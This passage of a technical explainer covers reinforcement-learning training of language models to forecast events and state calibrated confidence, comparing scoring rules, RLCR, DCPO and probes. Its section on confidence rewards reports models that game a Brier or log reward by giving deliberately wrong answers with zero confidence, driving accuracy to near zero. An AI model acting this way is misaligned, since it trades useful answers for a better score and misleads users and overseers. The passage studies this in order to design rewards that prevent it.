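AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues' system, also learns to look for evidence. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and gave it tools to search a news archive, read articles and run calculations. The training set had 1,028 resolved Polymarket questions. The model forecast each question as of several past dates, which made 3,965 question-date pairs, and could access only articles published by the given date. The reward was the negative Brier score minus penalties for badly formatted output. The algorithm was GRPO without the division.

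A forecaster of this kind can go wrong by missing useful articles or by drawing the wrong probability from the ones it reads. Let q be the probabilities that the whole archive supports, h the probabilities that the retrieved articles support, and p the probabilities that the model reports. Ye and colleagues prove that, with the Brier score,

expected regret = average of |q − h|² + average of |h − p|²,

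where *regret* is how much worse the model scores than the best possible forecaster with access to the same archive, and |·|² adds up the squared differences over all outcomes. The first term is the *information gap* and the second is the *reporting gap*. Every proper score has a similar split, provided that no information about the outcome leaks in from elsewhere.

The reporting gap can include unused evidence as well as calibration error. In the town, using the yes/no version of the Brier score, a forecaster who never looks at the sky and always says 50% has an information gap of 0.09 and no reporting gap. If the forecaster looks at the sky but still says 50%, the whole 0.09 becomes a reporting gap, although the forecasts are calibrated. Forecaster B's reporting gap of 0.0225 is entirely calibration error. A smaller reporting gap can therefore mean better calibration, better use of the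 evidence, or both.

Ye and colleagues tested the model on later questions from two benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Many of these questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier scores below range from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Top choice correct | Brier, FutureX | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
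| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Trained on one date per question | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high setting | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 when more than two weeks remained before a question closed, and by 0.017 in the last three days. The single-date run had the same number of training updates per step but only about a quarter as many distinct forecasting situations, so some of the benefit may come from variety. A version of AlphaBet that carried notes from one date to the next did slightly worse on both benchmarks, possibly because its training did not specifically reward notes that helped later.

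### Swapping the evidence and the reader

To measure the two kinds of improvement separately, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after. They then asked several models to forecast from each collection without tools. The table gives Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo.

| Reader | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found by AlphaBet |
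|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

AlphaBet's articles improved every reader's score by 0.011 to 0.016. They helped two models from other companies too, so the training had taught AlphaBet to find generally useful evidence. But the improvement in reporting was about four times as large, with AlphaBet scoring 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained model when both were given the same articles.

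Over half of that advantage, 0.035, was present without any articles. The untrained model then scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability. Training therefore seems to have corrected poor default probabilities. The advantage was larger with articles, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that AlphaBet also makes better use of the articles.

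### Putting the division back

Ye and colleagues then tested the effect of restoring the division. They ran GRPO with and without it, using a Brier reward and a log reward in separate runs, and kept everything else the same. The next table shows the results on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps. Lower scores are better. Invalid answers get the worst possible score, and the column for valid answers excludes them from the averages.

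| Reward | Division | Invalid answers, of 3,188 | Brier, all answers | Brier, valid answers | Log score, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | 0.71 | 2.005 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | 0.67 | 1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | 0.78 | 2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | 0.68 | 1.542 |

With the Brier reward, more than half of the difference in Brier score comes from the 121 invalid answers, which don't measure how well the model judges probabilities. The log-reward runs are a better comparison because they had similar numbers of invalid answers, and their Brier scores still differed by 0.09. Training with the log reward and the division made the model's Brier score worse than its initial 0.731.

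On forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division significantly worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever of the two was the reward. It did not significantly change how often the top choice was right. The scores worsened mostly through higher calibration error, while resolution changed little. The standardized models were also more confident.

This differs from the results of Bereket and Leskovec, whose standardized models also separated cases less well. A likely reason is that 39 steps were too few to push most forecasts to the ends of the scale, where different forecasts merge. The standardized models in both studies were worse calibrated without being more informative.

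Some developers already leave the division out. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic did so when training a 120-billion-parameter model with groups of eight answers and a Brier reward. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a ready-made recipe, now uses the same reward.

### Staying close to the original model

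Training programs often subtract a second quantity from the reward, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which grows as the new model's answers become less typical of the old one. The penalty helps to keep the text readable, but it changes what the model is optimizing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best model under such a penalty is the original one tilted toward answers with high rewards. *CDE* (2025) gives the formula for a single training step. If β is the weight of the penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

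old probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the original model forecasts 95% on nine cloudy days out of ten and the correct 80% on the tenth. Forecasting 80% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0225. With β = 0.1, the optimal trained model forecasts 80% only 12% of the time. With β = 0.01 it does so 51% of the time, and with β = 0.001 almost always. A strong penalty therefore preserves the original model's habits, including any overconfidence.

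For this reason, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues removed both the KL penalty and the division before comparing five scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). AlphaBet's training had no KL penalty either. A small KL penalty doesn't always do visible harm, since Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 in the gene experiment and still got good calibration without the division.

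GRPO and PPO also use *clipping*, which limits how much a batch of answers can change the model when the algorithm reuses that batch for several updates. Clipping could bias forecasts too. Bereket and Leskovec tried a common limit and one 200 times stricter on their artificial data. The ECE stayed below 0.01 for every method without the division, so clipping did not noticeably distort the incentive.

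### Limiting the worst penalty

The log score has no upper limit, so programs that use it as a reward have to impose one. How they do this affects whether forecasters still get the best expected reward by reporting their true probabilities.

In AlphaBet's log-reward runs, the program raised the probability of the observed outcome to 0.1% if it was lower, which capped the penalty at 6.9. Ye and colleagues show that the capped score is no longer proper. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.2%. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0144. A forecast of 0% has no penalty if the event does not happen and a penalty of 6.9 if it does, so its expected penalty is 0.0138. Under this cap, a 0% forecast scores better than an honest one for any yes/no event with a chance below about 0.27%. A lower cap widens this range. Levy capped the penalty at 5, which makes 0% score better for any event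 less likely than about 1.8% if the reward is the log score of a single outcome.

Turtel and colleagues instead clipped every forecast to the range from 0.1% to 99.9% before scoring it. A forecast of 0% then counts as 0.1% whether or not the event happens, so claiming certainty brings no advantage. The score remains proper, but it treats all forecasts below 0.1% the same and penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the unclipped log score would. Bereket and Leskovec avoided the problem by allowing only answers from 1% to 99%, so their models could not report a one-in-a-thousand chance.

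## Five scoring rules compared in one language model

All strictly proper scoring rules share the same optimum, but real training stops short of it, even when the training algorithm doesn't distort the reward. Different rules may therefore produce different forecasters. Turtel and colleagues tested this by training one language model five times, each time with a different rule as the reward.

The model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions concerned news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The answer was "yes" for 27% of the training questions. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026. Each question came with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. The training algorithm was GRPO without the division that encourages overconfidence. Each run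 used 6,400 questions (200 steps of 32), which is less than one pass through the training set, so memorization is unlikely to explain any miscalibration.

### Which errors each rule stresses

Besides the log and Brier scores, the researchers used the spherical score and two members of the *beta family*. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, introduced this family and explained how to compare such rules. Every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted mixture of simple decisions. The organizer of the daily fair, who would lose $100 to rain, should rent a $60 tent if the chance of rain is above 60% and a $90 tent if it is above 90%. A proper score adds up the costs of such decisions over all possible thresholds, and rules differ in the weight w(c) they give to each threshold c. If the true probability is q, the extra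 expected penalty for stating p is

d(p, q) = ∫ (c − q) w(c) dc, with c running from q to p.

The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. With w(c) = 2, the formula gives the familiar (p − q)². The log score has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit toward 0% and 100%. The spherical score gives almost three times as much weight to 50% as to the extremes. For a beta score, the weight is proportional to

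c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1),

and Buja and colleagues recommend it for decisions with a threshold near α/(α + β). For Beta(2,8) that is 20%, and 98% of the weight lies below 50%. For Beta(8,8) it is 50%, and about 97% of the weight lies between 25% and 75%.

The differences are large. The next table compares two errors of ten percentage points, saying 20% when the true probability is 10% and saying 60% when it is 50%.

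| Rule | Penalty for the first error divided by penalty for the second |
|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 27 |
| Log | 1.8 |
| Brier | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.6 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.02 |

Most of the questions resolved "no", so many of the true probabilities were presumably low. Beta(8,8) gives a model little reward for estimating low probabilities accurately.

Buja and colleagues expected the choice of scoring rule to matter most for models that cannot match the true probabilities, such as logistic regression, and less for flexible models. A large language model is flexible, but 200 training steps may leave it far from its optimum.

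### Results on new questions

The researchers sampled five forecasts for each test question and scored all of them. The log scores below have the opposite sign from the original, so lower is better.

| Reward | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Log score | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.110 | 0.725 | 0.186 | 0.559 | 663 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.741 | 0.165 | 0.513 | 454 |
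| Brier | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.165 | 0.519 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.527 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.737 | 0.168 | 0.522 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.737 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 2,692 |

Training improved both calibration and informativeness under every rule. The untrained model had room to improve on both, so nothing forced an exchange.

The improvement in Brier score is well established. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.030 for log training, and even for Beta(8,8) it narrowly excludes zero. The evidence on AUC is weaker. With 965 questions, each model's AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, although the differences between models are more reliable because all the models were tested on the same questions. When the researchers scored only one forecast per question, the Beta(8,8) model's AUC was 0.726, slightly below the untrained model's 0.729.

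Beta(8,8) did worse than Brier training on both calibration and informativeness, so it did not trade one for the other. Its AUC is about the same as those of the spherical and Beta(2,8) models, and its main weakness is calibration. Its log score is barely better than the untrained model's, as one would expect from a rule that barely penalizes errors at low probabilities.

The results for the log and Brier models look more like a trade-off. The log-trained model was better calibrated, with an ECE 0.013 lower, while the Brier-trained model was more informative, with an AUC 0.010 higher. If these differences were real, a developer could choose between calibration and informativeness by choosing the reward.

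### An exchange that did not repeat

Training is partly random, for example in which answers the model samples, so the researchers repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each.

| Reward | ECE, average and range | AUC, average and range | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 (0.031 to 0.063) | 0.7395 (0.735 to 0.743) | 0.1651 |
| Brier | 0.066 (0.059 to 0.073) | 0.7395 (0.733 to 0.752) | 0.1662 |

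The average AUCs are identical, so the apparent advantage of Brier training in informativeness disappeared. Two Brier runs that differed only in seed could be 0.019 apart in AUC, nearly twice the original gap between the two rules. Log training kept its advantage in calibration, although its worst run had a higher ECE than the best Brier run. It even had a slightly better average Brier score than Brier training. In this experiment, log training produced somewhat better calibration with no measurable loss of informativeness.

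The other three rules had only one run each. Beta(8,8)'s ECE is 0.039 higher than the original Brier run's, a gap larger than the spread between seeds for either repeated rule. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain its poor calibration, though it could easily explain the order of the AUCs.

Two features of the design also make it hard to attribute the differences to the rules alone. First, all five runs used the same settings, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. But the maximum penalty for a forecast is 6.9 under the capped log score, about 1 under the Brier score and only about 0.5 under Beta(8,8). Settings that suit one rule may not suit another, and Turtel and colleagues did not tune them for each rule. Second, the models came to write answers of very different lengths. The Beta(8,8) model wrote more than seven times as much as the spherical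 one, so it used far more computation per question, and longer reasoning may itself affect calibration.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can make different kinds of error. To look for such differences, the researchers used a model developed for human forecasters in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021). Ville Satopää and the psychologist Philip Tetlock worked on both studies.

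The 2021 paper introduces the idea with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25% before either toss. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary because the forecaster has *information*. A second forecaster also sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so they say 60% or 0%. Their forecasts average 30% instead of 25%, and this error is *bias*. A third forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. They also say 50% or 0%, but the variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is *noise*.

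For real events, the model supposes that an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, Z*, is positive. The forecaster has only an impression of this sum, Z. Both follow normal distributions, and Z* has a variance of 1. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*,

information γ = covariance of Z and Z*,

noise δ = variance of Z − γ.

A forecaster with a γ of 1 would be omniscient. In the model, forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise, so they report the probability that would be correct if they had neither.

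These three components do not correspond neatly to calibration and informativeness. Bias harms only calibration, and recalibration can remove it. Noise harms both. It makes forecasts overconfident, because the forecaster treats it as evidence, and it also blurs the distinction between likely and unlikely events. Recalibration can cure the overconfidence but not the blurring. Satopää and colleagues show that a forecaster who corrects for bias and noise does as well as a noise-free forecaster with information of

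γ² / (γ + δ).

This is 0.11 for a forecaster with γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, and also for one with γ = 0.4 and δ = 1.02. The second forecaster has a third more information but twice the noise, and separates events no better.

The 2021 study applied the model to the IARPA forecasting tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question was resolved. Compared with untrained individuals, superforecasters had more information (0.60 against 0.32) and much less noise (0.28 against 1.02). By the formula above, superforecasters' usable information was about 0.41, against 0.08 for untrained individuals. Their lower noise accounted for a 23.5% reduction in the Brier score, lower bias for 15% and extra information for 8%. This is compatible with the earlier finding that superforecasters owed much of their advantage to resolution, because reducing noise raises resolution. Training in probabilistic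 reasoning also helped individuals almost entirely by reducing noise.

The next table gives each component's estimated contribution to the language models' improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
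| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Unlike the human forecasters, the language models improved mostly by reducing bias, though for Beta(8,8) better information contributed about as much. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so they had probably learned to stop overestimating how often events would happen, which is a bias that a simple recalibration could largely correct.

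Brier training added the most information, slightly more than Beta(8,8), and log training left the least noise. In the repeat with three seeds, the Brier models again had more estimated information than the log models, but also more noise and more bias, each with a probability above 99.9%. That probability assumes normal distributions and treats the three runs of each kind as interchangeable forecasters, so it does not show that the same would happen with another model or data set.

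Under the formula, more information with more noise can leave AUC unchanged, and the average AUCs were equal. For someone who uses a single forecast, the contrast is therefore not a trade-off between calibration and informativeness, but it could matter to someone who combines several. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so a noisy but well-informed forecaster should gain more from it. In the original runs, taking the median of five forecasts raised the AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 for the Brier model and from 0.741 to 0.752 for the log model. The Brier model's larger gain fits this explanation, but it comes from only one run of each model.

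### Other models trained on resolved events

Two earlier studies by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (both 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in a similar way. *Future-as-Label* used the log score and 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles. It tested the model on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* used the Brier score and 5,609 questions about risks that US companies had disclosed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One question was whether the betting company DraftKings would report having to stop operating in any state because of a new ban.

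Neither study reports AUC, but the Brier score and ECE together give some idea of informativeness. The average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, so the Brier score minus the squared ECE is an approximate upper limit on the refinement error.

| Test | Model | ECE | Brier score | Refinement error, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Untrained | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.200 |
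| Metaculus | Trained | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| Generated news questions | Untrained | 0.173 | 0.243 | 0.213 |
| Generated news questions | Trained | 0.060 | 0.198 | 0.194 |
| SEC risks | Untrained | 0.142 | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| SEC risks | Trained | 0.029 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| SEC risks | GPT-5 | 0.081 | 0.199 | 0.192 |

Calibration improved greatly on all three tests. The upper limits on refinement error also fell, which suggests that informativeness rose, though the untrained models' refinement errors could have been well below their limits if their calibration gaps were very uneven. On the SEC questions, always stating the long-run frequency would have scored 0.224. The untrained model did worse, so its miscalibration outweighed any informativeness in its forecasts. The trained model did better, which requires some ability to tell the cases apart.

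GPT-5, a larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored almost the same as the trained model on the SEC questions despite much worse calibration. Its forecasts must therefore have been more informative, unless the trained model has some large calibration gaps that don't show up in its ECE. The study presents its model as outperforming GPT-5, which is true for someone who uses the forecasts unadjusted, but a user able to recalibrate them would probably do better with GPT-5.

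None of these studies compares the trained model with a recalibrated version of the untrained one. Xu and colleagues call for such a comparison, with equal data and computation, because improvements attributed to training may otherwise include corrections that a simpler method could make. In the comparison of five rules, the untrained model's ECE of 0.110 implies that miscalibration added at least about 0.012 to its Brier score. Brier training improved that score by 0.021, so ideal recalibration could have achieved more than half of the improvement. However, order-preserving recalibration could not have produced the higher AUC, if that gain is real.

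Benjamin Turtel and several of his co-authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells tools for building forecasting models. All three studies used the company's tools to create questions, and the SEC study's abstract promotes its platform. The company has published the test questions from the SEC study and the training data and finished model from *Future-as-Label*, so outsiders can check some of the results. The Metaculus test is less exposed to this conflict of interest because the company did not write the questions.

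Evidence from outside the company is mixed. Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, found that their method, AlphaBet, improved forecasts on both of their benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. They also trained the same starting model with another group's method, OpenForecaster, which, like AlphaBet, learns from resolved questions but uses a fixed set of articles for each. On FutureX, this improved both the share of correct top choices and the Brier score. On Forecast-Dojo, the share of correct top choices rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.8%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. Ye and colleagues suggest that OpenForecaster did less well than AlphaBet because the resulting model searched less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

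## Forecasters that can choose what is scored

In the experiments so far, someone else wrote the questions and the forecasts did not affect the outcomes, so a forecaster could improve a proper score only by forecasting better. In two common situations, a forecaster can also improve its score in other ways. When a model answers a question and then states its confidence, its choice of answer determines which event the confidence refers to. And a published forecast can change whether the event happens.

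### Certain to be wrong

Suppose a model has to answer a factual question and state the probability that its answer is right. If its best guess has a 60% chance of being right and it states 60% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it instead answers "unknown" and states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and gets a perfect Brier score of 0, even though its answer is useless.

The problem is in the uncertainty term of Murphy's split of the Brier score, which depends on the long-run frequency of the outcome being forecast. In the town, that outcome was rain, and the weather alone fixed its frequency. Here the outcome is whether the model's own answer is right, so a model can bring the frequency to zero by always answering wrongly, which makes the uncertainty term zero.

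Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer correctly, then trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy, Brier score and ECE all fell to zero on all their tests. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, got the same result with both the Brier and the log score. Their models answered fewer than one question in a thousand correctly.

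### Adding a reward for being right

The remedy of Damani and colleagues, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q = p, the expected reward is

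p(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p)p² = p².

An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and one that is certain to be wrong earns 0. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence in it.

Replacing the Brier term with the log score breaks this scheme. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

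If the best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model's expected score is −0.19, so it would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and score zero. Tan and colleagues calculate that this holds whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues prove a general result for rewards of the form λ × *correct* − S(q, *correct*), where S is a scoring rule and λ is the bonus for a right answer. Honest confidence is optimal if S is proper. A likelier answer is never worse than a less likely one exactly when

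S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q.

The left side is the penalty when the answer is right minus the penalty when it is wrong. It is positive at low confidence, because the stated confidence is then further from the outcome if the answer is right, and the bonus has to make up the difference. With the Brier score it is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. With the log score it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough for every q. The theorem describes the best policy under the reward but doesn't show whether training finds it.

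Tan and colleagues extend this to rewards in which the bonus itself depends on confidence, and connect it to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for discouraging guesses. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Averaging such quizzes over many thresholds produces a reward under which deliberate mistakes never raise the expected reward. RLCR's reward is one of these averages, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold, so quizzes with lower thresholds count for more.

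### Do models find the loophole?

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards. One data set was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed two paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions no longer contained the information needed to answer them. The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly.

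| Reward | Giving up pays if the chance of being right is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log | about 1.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

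Forecasters lost more right answers where they had more incentive to give up. Doubling the Brier term reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, where giving up is more often the higher-scoring choice. Shrinking the log term made the loophole too small to have a visible effect. Limiting confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5% would close the loophole completely.

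A reward that works on one data set may fail on another, because models do not always find a loophole that exists. Doubling the Brier term hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Damani and colleagues saw a similar contrast with the log term. In an artificial task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the log term it always declined to predict, while with the Brier term it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the log term lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%.

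### Results with RLCR

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness. For that model, they used either the confidence it stated or the confidence given by a second model trained to judge its answers. AUC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

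| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, second model judges | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's confidence did not indicate which of its answers were right. RLCR made confidence calibrated and informative but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Its expected calibration error on unfamiliar tests was still high, at 0.21.

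On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. The second model reached the same ECE and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. This approach takes more compute because it requires training and running two large models.

A model can also get a low ECE by accident. The correctness-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question in every test. It looked well calibrated on a test of common-sense questions because it got about 90% of them right, but its confidence on that test was about as useful as forecaster A's 50% chance of rain.

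### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy and training for calibration conflict. They prove that the two training steps point in opposing directions when a model is overconfident on average but more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right answers more common, which raises average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it.

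The conflict depends on the proof holding accuracy fixed when it works out the calibration step. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with 75% confidence in its right answers and 67% in its wrong ones, so its average confidence is 70%. If training makes it right 50% of the time and leaves those two confidence levels the same, average confidence rises to 71%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 to 21 percentage points. The gap grows only if the new confidence is compared with the old accuracy. Because confidence lies between 0% and 100%, turning wrong answers into right ones without changing the two confidence levels can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The two goals may still interfere inside a real network, but experiments would have to test that.

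Ma and colleagues' experiments give some evidence of interference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics in three ways: for correctness alone, with RLCR, and with their method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization). They trained the same starting model on code for LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
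|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.105 | 90.2%, 0.051 | 90.2%, 0.049 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 41.6%, 0.188 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3%, 0.593 | 24.1%, 0.134 | 28.3%, 0.130 |
| Average of five mathematics tests | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 32.0%, 0.393 | 26.7%, 0.231 | 31.4%, 0.223 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the hardest tests and raised it on easier ones. Average accuracy in mathematics fell by less than one point. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the loss there is about two problems, but the loss on programming is harder to dismiss.

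RLCR's formula suggests a reason for this pattern. At confidence q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. When a model is only 10% confident, being right therefore adds 0.2 to the reward, compared with 1 under the correctness reward. RLCR always rewards improvement, but only weakly on problems where the model has low confidence. One of Tan and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They tested a reward that never favors deliberate mistakes but, at low confidence, adds only about half as much as RLCR for being right. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy on roughly the easiest third of the material fell from 53% to 33% under this reward, but only to 51% under RLCR.

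DCPO avoids this problem by rewarding different parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and the answer only for correctness. It rewards the confidence statement that follows for being close to a target, which mixes the correctness of that answer with the share of right answers in the whole group. A deliberate mistake then earns nothing, because the confidence reward does not reach the answer's tokens. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

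Damani and colleagues got a less favorable result from separation. They took their correctness-only model and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis of its own uncertainty and its stated confidence. Accuracy was 62.0%, within 0.1 points of RLCR's, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.69. They suggest that a finished correctness-only model may be a poor starting point, and that learning both tasks together may help each. DCPO also trains both at once, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but it is unclear from them how much of DCPO's advantage comes from separation.

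DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper score. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight and the model is right on 80% of its attempts at a question. The target is then about 90% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would get the highest reward by always reporting 90% confidence. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper score.

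### Forecasting the speed of programs

The loophole disappears if the model has to forecast a quantity it cannot choose. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, asked language models how fast a program would run on a graphics processor compared with a reference version. The models gave a probability for each of eight speed ranges. Good forecasts would save time by letting programmers run only the most promising candidates.

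The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter open model, with three rewards and tested it on 480 programs. "Speed recovered" is the speed of the fastest program among the model's top-ranked candidates, as a percentage of the fastest available. ECE compares the probability the model gave its top range with how often that range was right.

| Reward | Change in speed recovered (higher is better) | Change in ECE (lower is better) |
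|---|---|---|
| Top range correct | −1.3 points | −0.031 |
| Top range correct, and CRPS | −1.1 points | −0.025 |
| Top range correct, and Brier | +2.1 points | −0.106 |

Rewarding only a correct top range resembles training on the misclassification rate, so it gives the model no feedback on most of the distribution. Adding the Brier score improved calibration the most. The ranking seemed to improve too, but the evidence is weak because the untrained model's result varied by about 3.9 points (one standard deviation) between repeats. ECE improved by far more than the variation between repeats, but it started at 0.441, so the trained model was still badly calibrated.

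All three rewards made the model's single best guess at the speed less accurate, by 0.10 to 0.13 times the reference speed. Khan and colleagues expected the CRPS to produce the best ranking because it gives credit for near misses, but the Brier score did. The Brier score also improved calibration the most, so the comparison does not show a trade-off between calibration and informativeness.

### What models do not say

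A model's stated confidence may leave out information that the model has. Researchers look for this information by training a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. Training the probe does not change the model.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. A probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093, but it was no better at separating right from wrong forecasts (AUC 0.756 compared with 0.758). A simple recalibration of the stated confidence might have done as well.

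In two general-purpose models, the probes also separated right from wrong forecasts better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.78 against 0.67 and 0.69. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning that had already revealed the answer or the probability. After the researchers excluded such cases, the advantage remained clear in only one model.

They also trained a model on mathematics with the DCPO recipe and then probed it. The probe had an AUC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the best alternative, so even this training had left useful information unused. Recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. A user of this model would therefore have to choose between better calibration and better discrimination, or try recalibrating the probe as well.

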